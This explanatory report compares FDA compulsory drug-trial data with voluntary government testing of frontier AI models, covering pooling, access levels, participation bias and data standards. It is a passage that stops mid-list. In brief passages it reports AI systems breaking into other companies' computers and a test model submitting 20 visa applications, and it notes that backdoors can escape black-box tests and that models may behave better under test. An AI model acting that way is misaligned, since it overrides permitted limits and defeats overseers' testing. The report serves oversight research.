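# Compulsory drug trial data and voluntary AI model access: what regulators can learn by pooling across companies

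## What pooling means, and what drug and AI regulators have to pool

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses clinical trials that companies run and report themselves to decide whether they may sell a new drug in the United States. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, mostly by agreement with the companies that train them. Both kinds of agency usually examine one product at a time, but over the years they gather evidence on many similar products from competing companies and can then examine what it shows about those products as a class.

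Pooling means combining evidence from several companies' products to answer a question that one company's evidence is not enough to answer. An FDA analyst is pooling when they merge the trials of ten related drugs to look for a rare side effect. An institute is also pooling when it gives models from six companies the same hacking tasks and compares the scores. Reviewing one company's application is not pooling, however thorough the review. In drug regulation, the company that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval is called the sponsor. A company that trains AI models is called a developer.

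Three public bodies matter most on the AI side. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models under voluntary agreements, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has had legal power to demand information and model access since August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. AISI and CAISI are testing institutes, meaning government bodies that mainly test advanced models, while the AI Office is mainly a regulator. CAISI was recently renamed,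 and its web page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most documents about its work use the older name.

### Four questions for pooled evidence

The simplest use of pooling is to find out how common a failure is across companies. Single trials often miss rare harms. Suppose that every drug in a class causes a serious reaction in one patient in 5,000. A trial that gives one of these drugs to 1,000 patients has about an 82 percent chance of recording no case. Ten such trials from ten sponsors, taken together, have about a 14 percent chance of missing the reaction. Sponsors also rarely plan trials around such harms. According to FDA guidance, late-stage trials mostly aim to establish effectiveness, and the search for safety problems before approval is often exploratory.

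The same arithmetic applies to AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and staff normally ran each task ten times on each model. If a model misbehaves in one run in a hundred, ten runs will probably miss it. Pooling ten runs from each of 30 models gives a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, if all the models misbehave at that rate.

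They may not share it, and so it matters whether companies differ. A test result for one model has four parts:

*result = overall average + developer's departure from that average + model's departure from its developer's norm + chance*

Between-developer variation is how far typical results differ from one developer to another, apart from chance and from differences among one developer's own models. Extra test runs reduce only the variation due to chance. An institute that has tested a single model from each developer cannot separate differences between developers from differences between models, however many runs it does. It needs several models from each developer, and enough developers for a useful estimate of the variation between them. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, which limits the precision of that estimate under any access agreement.

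Explaining why companies' results differ takes more information than showing that they do. If one sponsor's drug damages the liver more often than a rival's, the cause could be the molecule, the dose or the age of the patients in the trial, so an analyst needs a record of each for every trial in the pool. If one developer's models help with dangerous chemistry more readily than another's, the cause could be the training data, the training that teaches a model to refuse, or the filters around it. If six developers differ in a dozen ways, several explanations will fit their scores equally well, and an institute may have to alter a model and retest it to choose between them.

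Pooled evidence can also show change during the use of a single product and change from one generation of products to the next. The FDA guidance illustrates the first with interferons, drugs whose flu-like side effects tend to come at the start of treatment and then fade, a pattern that a simple count of side effects hides. As an example of the second, the UK AI Security Institute found that models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about 50 percent by the time of its report, which covers models released up to October 2025. A series of short tests, one for each new model, is enough to show change between generations, but it reveals little about how one model behaves over months of use.

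An agency can answer one of these questions without answering the others. AISI's trends report aggregates results across companies to show the direction of progress, and its introduction states that the report is not meant to compare particular models or developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a case closer to the question of how common a failure is. The data company Scale AI, working with CAISI, put 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses to roughly 30 models. The models answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. This finding is about models in general and does not by itself show which developers do worse or why.

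### How a drug reaches the FDA, and how a model reaches an institute

According to an FDA infographic, a sponsor tests a new compound on animals and then submits an application to begin human trials, which covers the drug's composition and manufacturing. The sponsor runs the trials in three phases on growing numbers of people and compiles the results into a new drug application. That application contains reports on all studies, data and analyses, including studies from outside the United States, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, a public account of drug review. A medical officer and a statistician then review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The team has six to ten months to decide.

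An archived handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes how FDA reviewers redo or extend a sponsor's analyses, for instance to see whether a drug works in a group of patients that the sponsor did not examine separately. They can do this because the FDA receives patient-level data, with a separate record for each patient instead of totals and averages, and now receives it in common formats (the CDISC standards). The same records make it possible to pool data across sponsors.

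Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. In their account, a regulator such as the FDA sees trials and results on roughly the same schedule as the firm, though with less precision, and the firm sometimes has parts of the late-stage trial records that the regulator lacks.

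An AI model's path is shorter. The developer trains the model and runs its own tests, called internal evaluations. It may then give a testing institute access, often for a few days before release. The institute runs its own tasks on the model and records a transcript of the inputs, outputs and any actions the model took in each run. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

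The terms of access vary from case to case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers who open non-public information to outside assessors typically do so through custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. This variation matters more for pooling than for a single test. If one developer allows a week in March and another allows three weeks in September on a narrower list of topics, the two sets of results overlap only in part. An institute's pooled evidence also may not reach anyone else. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

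### Counterparts

The two systems produce records that look alike, and much of the case for an "FDA for AI" depends on this resemblance. Comparing the records is useful, but they correspond only loosely.

| Drug regulation | AI testing | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level data: what happened to each person in a trial | Transcripts: what a model did in each test run | A transcript shows behaviour, seldom harm to a person |
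| Sponsors' trials | Developers' internal evaluations | The FDA relies on sponsors' trials; institutes mostly run their own tests |
| A drug's composition and manufacturing data | A model's training information | Composition identifies a drug; training information explains a model's behaviour only in part |

A drug trial records what happened to patients and usually compares them with people who did not take the drug, whereas a transcript shows only what a model produced. It may contain correct laboratory instructions without showing whether they would have helped anyone do damage. Studies with human participants are closer to drug trials. In one, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to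 7.9). Such studies need volunteers and time, so an institute cannot easily repeat them for every new model. Transcripts are easier to replicate, because an institute can give the same model the same task a hundred times under the same conditions, which is impossible with a patient.

Drug sponsors' trials and AI developers' internal evaluations are both tests that a company runs on a product it hopes to sell. The FDA would have almost nothing to review without the sponsor's trials, but an AI institute that never sees a developer's internal evaluations still has results from its own tests. The FDA also knows which trials exist because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, every drug under study in the United States must have an approved investigational status. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without any outsider knowing.

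Training information covers the data and methods a developer used to train a model. The FDA examines manufacturing partly to make sure a drug is consistent. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity among the things the agency checks. A drug's molecule stays the same from batch to batch, but developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, and nobody can yet predict what a model will do from a description of its training data. When pooled, both manufacturing records and training information offer possible reasons why one company's product behaves differently from another's.

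An agency can pool data only on failures that it has thought to define and count, and this weakness applies to everything in the table. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements and a long statistical record. Carpenter and Ezell count deep uncertainty about the possible harms of advanced AI among the main reasons why approval regulation fits it poorly.

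### Levels of access

How much an institute can count depends on what a developer lets it see. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about the model, and time for testing, which discussions of "access" often treat as one thing.

Model access can be graded by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), but cannot see its internal workings. Grey-box access adds a limited view of those workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access gives full access to the model's activations (the numbers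 it computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its results), and allows fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets. Internals access (access to a model's weights or activations) therefore starts in the grey-box range.

Model information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal evaluations, and safety measures. Charnock and colleagues combine all of this into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including the access given at the level below.

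| Level | Model access | Examples of model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training and with filters switched off | Topics left out of the training data; the developer's assertions about its internal evaluations | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed descriptions of internal evaluation methods; nothing further on training data | At least 20 business days |
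| AL3 | White-box | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal evaluation reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The levels follow the wording of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to the paper, AL1 is the least access the code allows, AL2 matches the state of the art and AL3 goes beyond it. In practice, AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below the AL1 minimum, but developers have also given AISI and CAISI details of their safety filters that belong to AL2. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The paper's account of current practice is based on public documents, so private arrangements may go further.

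"API-only" fairly describes much of the institutes' access, but not all of it. An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another over a network. API access usually means black-box access, in which a user sends a model inputs and reads its outputs without seeing how it computes them. An institute's black-box access can be much better than a customer's. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST, and AISI reports "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. In the EU, the AI Act allows the Commission to request access through APIs or by further means, including source code (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

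More of one kind of access does not make up for too little of another. Charnock and colleagues give two examples. Black-box tests will probably miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour, even if the evaluator has the full training data, and a week is too short to make use of a large body of documents. They are concerned with evaluating one model accurately. Pooling adds a condition, because a like-for-like comparison across developers can use only the kinds of access that all of them have granted. If five developers provide only outputs and a sixth also provides its model's internal probabilities, the six-way comparison can still use only outputs.

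Drug review and AI testing differ in seven respects that could limit what an agency learns by pooling:

- **Compulsion:** the law obliges sponsors to submit their data, while most developers take part by agreement.
- **Format:** sponsors submit trial data in common formats, and AI testing has no equivalent requirement.
- **Raw records:** the FDA holds records of individual patients, and an institute holds transcripts of the runs it has done itself.
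- **Who runs the tests:** sponsors run drug trials, and institutes run most of the tests they rely on.
- **Withheld information:** institutes rarely see training data or full internal evaluations.
- **Depth of access:** most testing stops at a model's outputs.
- **Duration:** drug trials and their review take months or years, and an institute may have a model for a week.

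## Compulsory submission and voluntary participation

A drug sponsor submits its trial data to the FDA because it cannot legally sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves the drug. An AI developer can release a model there without any government test, and a testing institute gets access before release only if the developer agrees. This difference affects pooled results because companies that decline to participate may have worse products than those that do, and more testing of the participants will not show how much worse.

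### What a drug sponsor must submit

Drug companies must submit trial data because section 505 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, found in the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce until the FDA has approved an application for it. Under subsection (b), the application must include "full reports of investigations" into whether the drug is safe and effective, list the drug's components, and describe how the company makes it.

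An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 314.50, specifies what a new drug application (NDA) must contain, and it bars companies from submitting only the trials that went well. According to the eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, a company must report every investigation of the drug that it has sponsored, along with any other relevant information it has obtained from any source. That includes unpublished papers and studies of uses for which the company is not seeking approval. If the company stopped a controlled trial early, it must still include the trial's plan and a short account of the results.

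The regulation also requires tables containing "the data on each patient in each study". The tables cover the earliest human trials and the controlled trials of phases 2 and 3, as well as safety data from the sponsor's other clinical studies. A sponsor may omit a table only if the FDA agrees in advance that it has no bearing on safety or effectiveness. Unless the FDA waives the requirement, the sponsor must also send the case report form for every patient, including those taking a placebo, who died during a trial or left it because of an adverse event (a medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause). Reviewers can ask for more, and a sponsor that takes longer than 30 days to answer risks a longer review.

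Reviewers need this material to judge a single drug, but the agency also ends up with the same kinds of records for every approved drug in a class. The records include patients who did not take the drug, so an analyst can compare rates of harm within each trial before combining trials. The FDA's separate rules on data formats make the trials easier to combine.

The FDA has power over a company well before the company applies for approval of a drug. Under section 505(i), a company may start a human trial 30 days after the FDA receives information on the trial's design and on the drug's chemistry and earlier tests. The FDA can stop the trial at any time by imposing a clinical hold, for example if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants.

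### Demands after approval, and the cost of refusing

A company's duties continue after its drug goes on sale. Section 505(k) requires it to keep records of clinical experience with the drug and to report any data the FDA finds necessary to decide whether to withdraw approval. FDA staff may copy and verify those records at any reasonable time.

Since 2007 the same subsection has also directed the FDA to build a system for finding risks in drugs already on sale, using data that sponsors do not control, such as Medicare records and private insurance claims. Congress set targets of at least 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. Pooling is an explicit purpose of the system. Under the U.S. Code, the system's data include "standardized analytic files" for combining records from different sources, and the FDA may commission research into unresolved safety questions about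 whole classes of drugs.

A sponsor that withholds information before approval may never get to sell its drug, because the FDA must refuse an application, after notice and a chance for a hearing, if it has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. The FDA can later withdraw an approval if the company repeatedly or deliberately fails to make required reports, or refuses to let officials see its records. An untrue statement of a material fact in the application is also a ground for withdrawal.

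These penalties work best before a drug enters the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report from an AI policy research group, attributes the FDA's leverage to its power to keep drugs off the market and finds that its ability to act drops significantly after a drug goes on sale. For example, Carpenter and Ezell note that companies whose drugs won approval in 2008 had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of them and had submitted eight studies for the FDA to review.

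### Evidence that the drug duty misses

Even a compulsory pool has gaps, because a company that abandons a drug after a bad trial never files an application and so never has to supply the patient-level tables that go with one. The FDA may have received reports during the trial, but Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators generally observe failed products less thoroughly than successful ones. They add that even in drug regulation, many pivotal trials, the ones on which approval mainly depends, go unreported.

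Suppose ten companies develop related drugs and three of them give up because their versions damage the liver. An analyst who pools the other seven companies' applications will underestimate how often drugs of this type harm the liver. This would mislead a chemist who wants to know whether the whole family of molecules is dangerous, but not a doctor choosing among the seven, since nobody can prescribe the other three. The FDA's pool covers nearly all drugs on sale but a much smaller share of the drugs that companies have tried.

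### Voluntary access in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required AI developers to report certain test results for the most capable models to the US government. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since then, federal testing before release has depended mainly on agreements with individual companies.

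Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced on 29 August 2024. Each agreement set up a framework for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

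On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST says the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The agreements have no basis in statute. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes them as commitments a company can withdraw from at any time, and notes that CAISI cannot compel disclosure or delay a release.

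A month later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second voluntary channel. He had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about competitiveness. The final version cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

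The order is narrower than the CAISI agreements. A model counts as "covered" if its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass. Regulators could use the results to compare the models most capable of hacking, but not to learn how a risk varies across developers' full ranges of models, because those below the threshold would be missing.

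The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so that nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, carry out independent assessments.

The administration finished its test framework by the order's deadline of 1 August 2026. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that a White House official gave no immediate details of what measures the tests would use or how the government would report results. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would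 not disclose who had seen the framework.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. By then, a coalition from the left and right was calling for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that developers of open-source models largely missed the preview the White House gave to other companies. A company that cannot read the terms can hardly decide whether to volunteer, so this secrecy could affect who joins the pool.

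### Whether CAISI still publishes

As the first section noted, the Associated Press reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The centre's earlier publications include an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Axios mentions. Partners have also published work done with CAISI's help, such as Scale AI's test of chemistry questions. The Associated Press report therefore describes a halt in CAISI's own publications, and does not show that every result from its collaborations stays secret.

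The voluntary arrangements do not appear to prevent such a halt. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI can still pool the results internally, but outside researchers cannot check its comparisons, and other countries' institutes would need a private channel to combine CAISI's results with theirs.

### How Washington interrupted AISI's access

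A developer's willingness to take part does not guarantee access, because its own government may object. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI has typically tested such models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports, citing Politico's sources, that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it on the basis that the developers are American, and said it was existing policy for every new frontier model. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

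On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The public record of the episode therefore comes largely from unnamed sources and one newspaper's account of the reversal.

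The reported change came 19 days after the launches, too late for testing before release. AISI could still examine the public versions, but it could not get the early results it normally collects. The gap affected the newest models from two leading developers at once, which could make progress look slower than it was in a series that tracks the abilities of the best models over time. Drug regulation is better protected against this kind of interruption, because a company that wants to sell a drug in Britain must satisfy the British regulator, whatever the US government prefers.

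### How missing companies distort a pool

When companies choose whether to join a pool, the pooled average failure rate can be much too low. Suppose six developers have models that fail a safety test in 1, 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 percent of runs, an average of 5 percent. If the two developers with the highest rates stay out, the average falls to 1.5 percent.

| Who takes part | Failure rates in the pool (%) | Average (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
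|---|---|---|---|
| All six developers | 1, 1, 2, 2, 10, 14 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| All except the two worst | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All except the two best | 2, 2, 10, 14 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| All six, but the worst submits a safer model | 1, 1, 2, 2, 10, 2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The standard deviation measures how widely developers' rates spread around their average. When the two worst developers stay out, the average falls by 70 percent and the standard deviation by 90 percent. An institute would conclude that failures are rare and, even less accurately, that it hardly matters which company trained a model.

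Testing the four participants more thoroughly does not help. With 1,000 runs on each developer's model, the institute's 95 percent confidence interval for their average would be about 1.1 to 1.9 percent. With 10,000 runs, it would narrow to about 1.4 to 1.6 percent. Both intervals exclude the true figure for the industry, and people would place more unwarranted confidence in the larger study.

If the institute knows which companies are missing, it can calculate the range of possible industry averages. With four of six developers measured, the average would be 1 percent if the two absent developers never failed, and about 34 percent if they always did. That range is too wide to guide policy, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 1.5 percent as the industry's rate. The institute would have more trouble spotting a developer that submits only its safer models, because the list of participants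 would look complete.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A careful developer might stay out because it dislikes the terms, while a developer with a poor reputation might join to improve it. An institute needs to find out why companies decline before it can guess the direction of the bias in its results.

An institute can partly fill the gap left by absent developers by testing models they have already released. It can buy ordinary access, or download the model if the developer has published the weights, without signing an agreement with the company. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek, which is not among the five companies named in its agreements of 2024 and 2026. In the example, customer access to the two absent developers' models could restore the missing rates of 10 and 14 percent, if the failures also occur in the public versions.

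However, a customer's version normally has its safeguards switched on. If the four participants have supplied models without safeguards, their results cannot be compared with those from the two public models, so the institute would have to test all six in their public form. It would then know how often each product fails as sold, but it could not compare what the underlying models can do without safeguards. Voluntary participation therefore limits comparisons of released products much less than comparisons of unreleased models or models without safeguards.

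The current gaps are probably smaller than those in the example. The Next Web says the five companies with CAISI agreements account for the vast majority of frontier AI development worldwide. But neither of CAISI's announcements names Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that the newer framework could also leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

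### Compulsory powers over AI developers

The EU AI Act contains the closest equivalent to the FDA's powers to obtain data. Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand the documentation that a provider of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly if those documents are not enough, or in order to investigate systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms from the most capable models). Since August 2026, a provider that refuses information or access has risked a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

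The Commission must give a legal basis and a purpose for each demand under Article 91. It could put similar questions to several developers to check their compliance, but it has no general power to collect data for research. The AI Now Institute argues that rich technology companies often treat regulatory fines as a budget item. The FDA, by contrast, controls market entry, so a sponsor cannot pay a fine to sell an unapproved drug.

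The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds something closer to a drug application. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the AI Office a model report for each model with systemic risk, normally before release. The report describes the model, the developer's assessment of the risks and its reasons for considering them acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code appeared in July 2025. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's obligations, but they can show compliance by other means. The AI Office may therefore receive model reports from some developers and differently organised evidence from others.

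California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and release a transparency report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law gives no state agency a right to test models, so it adds companies' disclosures to a pool but no independent test results.

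Since August 2023, China has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These assessments can produce results on many companies' systems. But much of the testing covers politically sensitive and otherwise prohibited content, so the results are of limited use for judging whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

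The UK government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models. AISI still relied on developers' consent in the autumn of 2026, as the interruption to its access showed.

US federal policy has begun to combine compulsory and voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 9 October 2026, the White House's AI task force declared that developers must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force's statement specified no penalties for noncompliance. *White House's AI task force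 gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter the following week.

Incident reports from every developer would form a separate pool, comparable to the FDA's reports of side effects. Without penalties for not reporting, though, a company has less reason to contribute the more it has to hide.

Other proposals would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines rules on transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). That information could help explain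 the differences between developers that show up in test scores.

### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary access has been quick to arrange. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations before the EU's enforcement powers began. Officials can also renegotiate an agreement without waiting for a legislature, which is useful when developers release important models every few months.

Voluntary participation may also encourage candour. A company under legal compulsion has reason to send only what the law requires. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models and versions whose safeguards they had reduced, though no US statute obliges them to. This access is more useful than a large file of compulsory documents for learning what models can do at their most dangerous.

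Critics reply that a company can withdraw when its results are bad. According to The Next Web, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its new model could legally release it without submitting it. The pool would then lack the result that regulators most need. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for future access may also hesitate to publish an unfavourable comparison.

The Next Web suggests that companies cooperate partly to avoid legislation, and that this incentive weakens if the government seems unlikely to legislate. Companies also have reasons to leave, since participants may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Participation could therefore change quickly, so coverage in May 2026 is weak evidence about coverage in later years.

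### Why an FDA for AI would be hard to build

Governments could instead copy the drug system and let a regulator block any model whose developer withholds evidence, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of this would work. Several of their reasons apply directly to pooling.

It is harder to define a single product for AI models than for drugs, because a drug's molecule does not change, while developers and users keep modifying models in ways that can alter their risks. A regulator has to decide when a modified model is new enough to need its own approval, and anyone pooling data has to decide whether different versions are similar enough to combine. Thousands of patients' experiences with a drug are comparable enough to add together, but an incident involving one version of a model may reveal little about the next.

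A regulator also has to know whom to regulate. Drug companies have compliance departments that produce regular reports and explain the company's work to officials. AI developers had less compliance infrastructure when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, and some had not documented their internal tests in detail, so a law requiring them to submit records could not have recovered the missing details. Companies that deploy another developer's model may lack the expertise or access to test it properly, even when their own changes affect its safety.

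Tests themselves may mislead, because evaluators tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better under test than in use. Compulsory testing of every model would remove the bias from missing companies but not these errors, and if every developer used the same flawed test, pooling the results would not expose the flaw.

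Enforcement would be hardest against companies that hide a model's existence. Carpenter and Ezell see some hope of detecting hidden models because frontier training requires enormous computing power, and data centre operators could notice large training runs. Cheaper training methods would weaken that check by allowing more small organisations to build capable models. Carpenter and Ezell do not consider these problems permanent, and expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of them.

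They also point out that a government can require testing or disclosure without giving itself the power of approval, as Executive Order 14110 did. Such a duty would be enough for pooling if every developer obeyed it. Drug companies' record on the studies they promise to carry out after approval gives some reason for caution.

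## Common data formats and common definitions

Data can be hard to combine even when companies are required to submit it. Two sponsors can each report every side effect in their trials and still use different file types, column names and words for the same symptom. The FDA now requires standard file formats and shared medical vocabularies, which remove many of these differences. AI testing has several voluntary formats but no compulsory one, and how much that matters depends on who ran the tests.

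### How the FDA made its formats binding

FDA guidance is normally only a recommendation, but section 745A(a) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the agency to set mandatory electronic formats through guidance. Sponsors must follow a format once at least 24 months have passed since the final version of the guidance. The FDA first published its study data guidance on 18 December 2014. The current edition, *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2021), covers studies that started after 17 December 2016 if a company submits them in an application to sell a new drug, a generic drug or certain biological products. For commercial investigational applications, which companies file before they begin human trials, it covers studies that started after 17 December 2017.

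Sponsors do not have to convert data from studies that began before 17 December 2016, according to a notice from the FDA (2016). Investigational applications for products not intended for sale are also exempt. Any other sponsor whose data do not conform risks a refusal to file, meaning the FDA will not accept the application for review. The agency grants waivers for particular versions of a standard, but not for data that follow no supported standard.

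The standards keep changing, so the FDA often accepts several versions at a time. Sponsors get at least a year's notice of a new version and two years' notice of a new standard, both counted from the 15 March after the announcement. In one example from the guidance, an update announced in May 2025 becomes compulsory only for studies that start after 15 March 2027. Since trials can last for years, an analyst who pools ten of them will probably have to handle several versions.

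Common formats make pooling data easier, but regulators can do it without them. The FDA pooled trials of antiepileptic drugs years before the rule requiring common formats took effect.

### One side effect, from a patient's words to a pooled table

Suppose a patient tells a trial investigator that her heart has been pounding. The investigator writes "pounding heart" on the case report form, along with the date and whether the event was serious.

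The sponsor then codes these words with the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which assigns many phrasings to one preferred term. Here the preferred term is "Palpitations", which belongs to the dictionary's group of cardiac disorders.

Next, the event becomes a row in the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), a standard trial-record layout from the nonprofit Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC). The row keeps the investigator's words next to the preferred term and identifies the patient by a code that must stay the same in all the sponsor's trials of that drug. Mistakes with this code are common, according to the FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025). Some sponsors have added zeros to it in one file but not in another, so software could not match the patient's records. Errors of this kind often force sponsors to resubmit their data.

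The sponsor adds the patient's age, sex and treatment, which are missing from the SDTM row, in a second dataset that follows CDISC's Analysis Data Model (ADaM) and is ready for statistical analysis. Another ADaM file has one row for every patient, including those who had no adverse events. Analysts need it to calculate rates, because a file of adverse events shows how many patients had palpitations but not how many took the drug.

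Finally, the sponsor describes the contents of every dataset in a metadata file called define.xml, and validation software checks the package. The FDA generally needs the demographic file, the file with one row per patient, and define.xml to assess whether a study conforms. The software can find a missing column or a forbidden value, but it cannot establish whether the investigator recorded an event correctly.

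If a second sponsor has tested a related drug, an analyst can stack the two companies' SDTM rows:

| Study | Patient | Investigator's words (AETERM) | Preferred term (AEDECOD) | Serious (AESER) | Start date (AESTDTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHA-301 | ALPHA-0042 | pounding heart | Palpitations | N | 2024-03-11 |
| BETA-12 | BETA-1177 | heart flutters on stairs | Palpitations | N | 2023-10-02 |

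This table uses real column codes with invented sponsors and patients. Because both files use the same columns, a short program can combine thousands of rows and count every case of palpitations, whatever words the investigators used. The analyst then looks up each patient's treatment and divides the number of cases in each treatment group by the number of patients in that group.

### Differences that remain after stacking

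Even trials of a single company's drug need more work before anyone can pool them. Kovvuri, McNichol and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Upcoming Integrated cSDRG!*, give an illustrative example with four such trials. Three of them used different versions of SDTM, and the fourth followed no standard. The company's programmers have to:

- merge the treatment names "Drug A1 + pre-med" and "Drug A2" into "Drug A"
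- move cholesterol results from a "lipids" category to "chemistry"
- convert laboratory results to the same units
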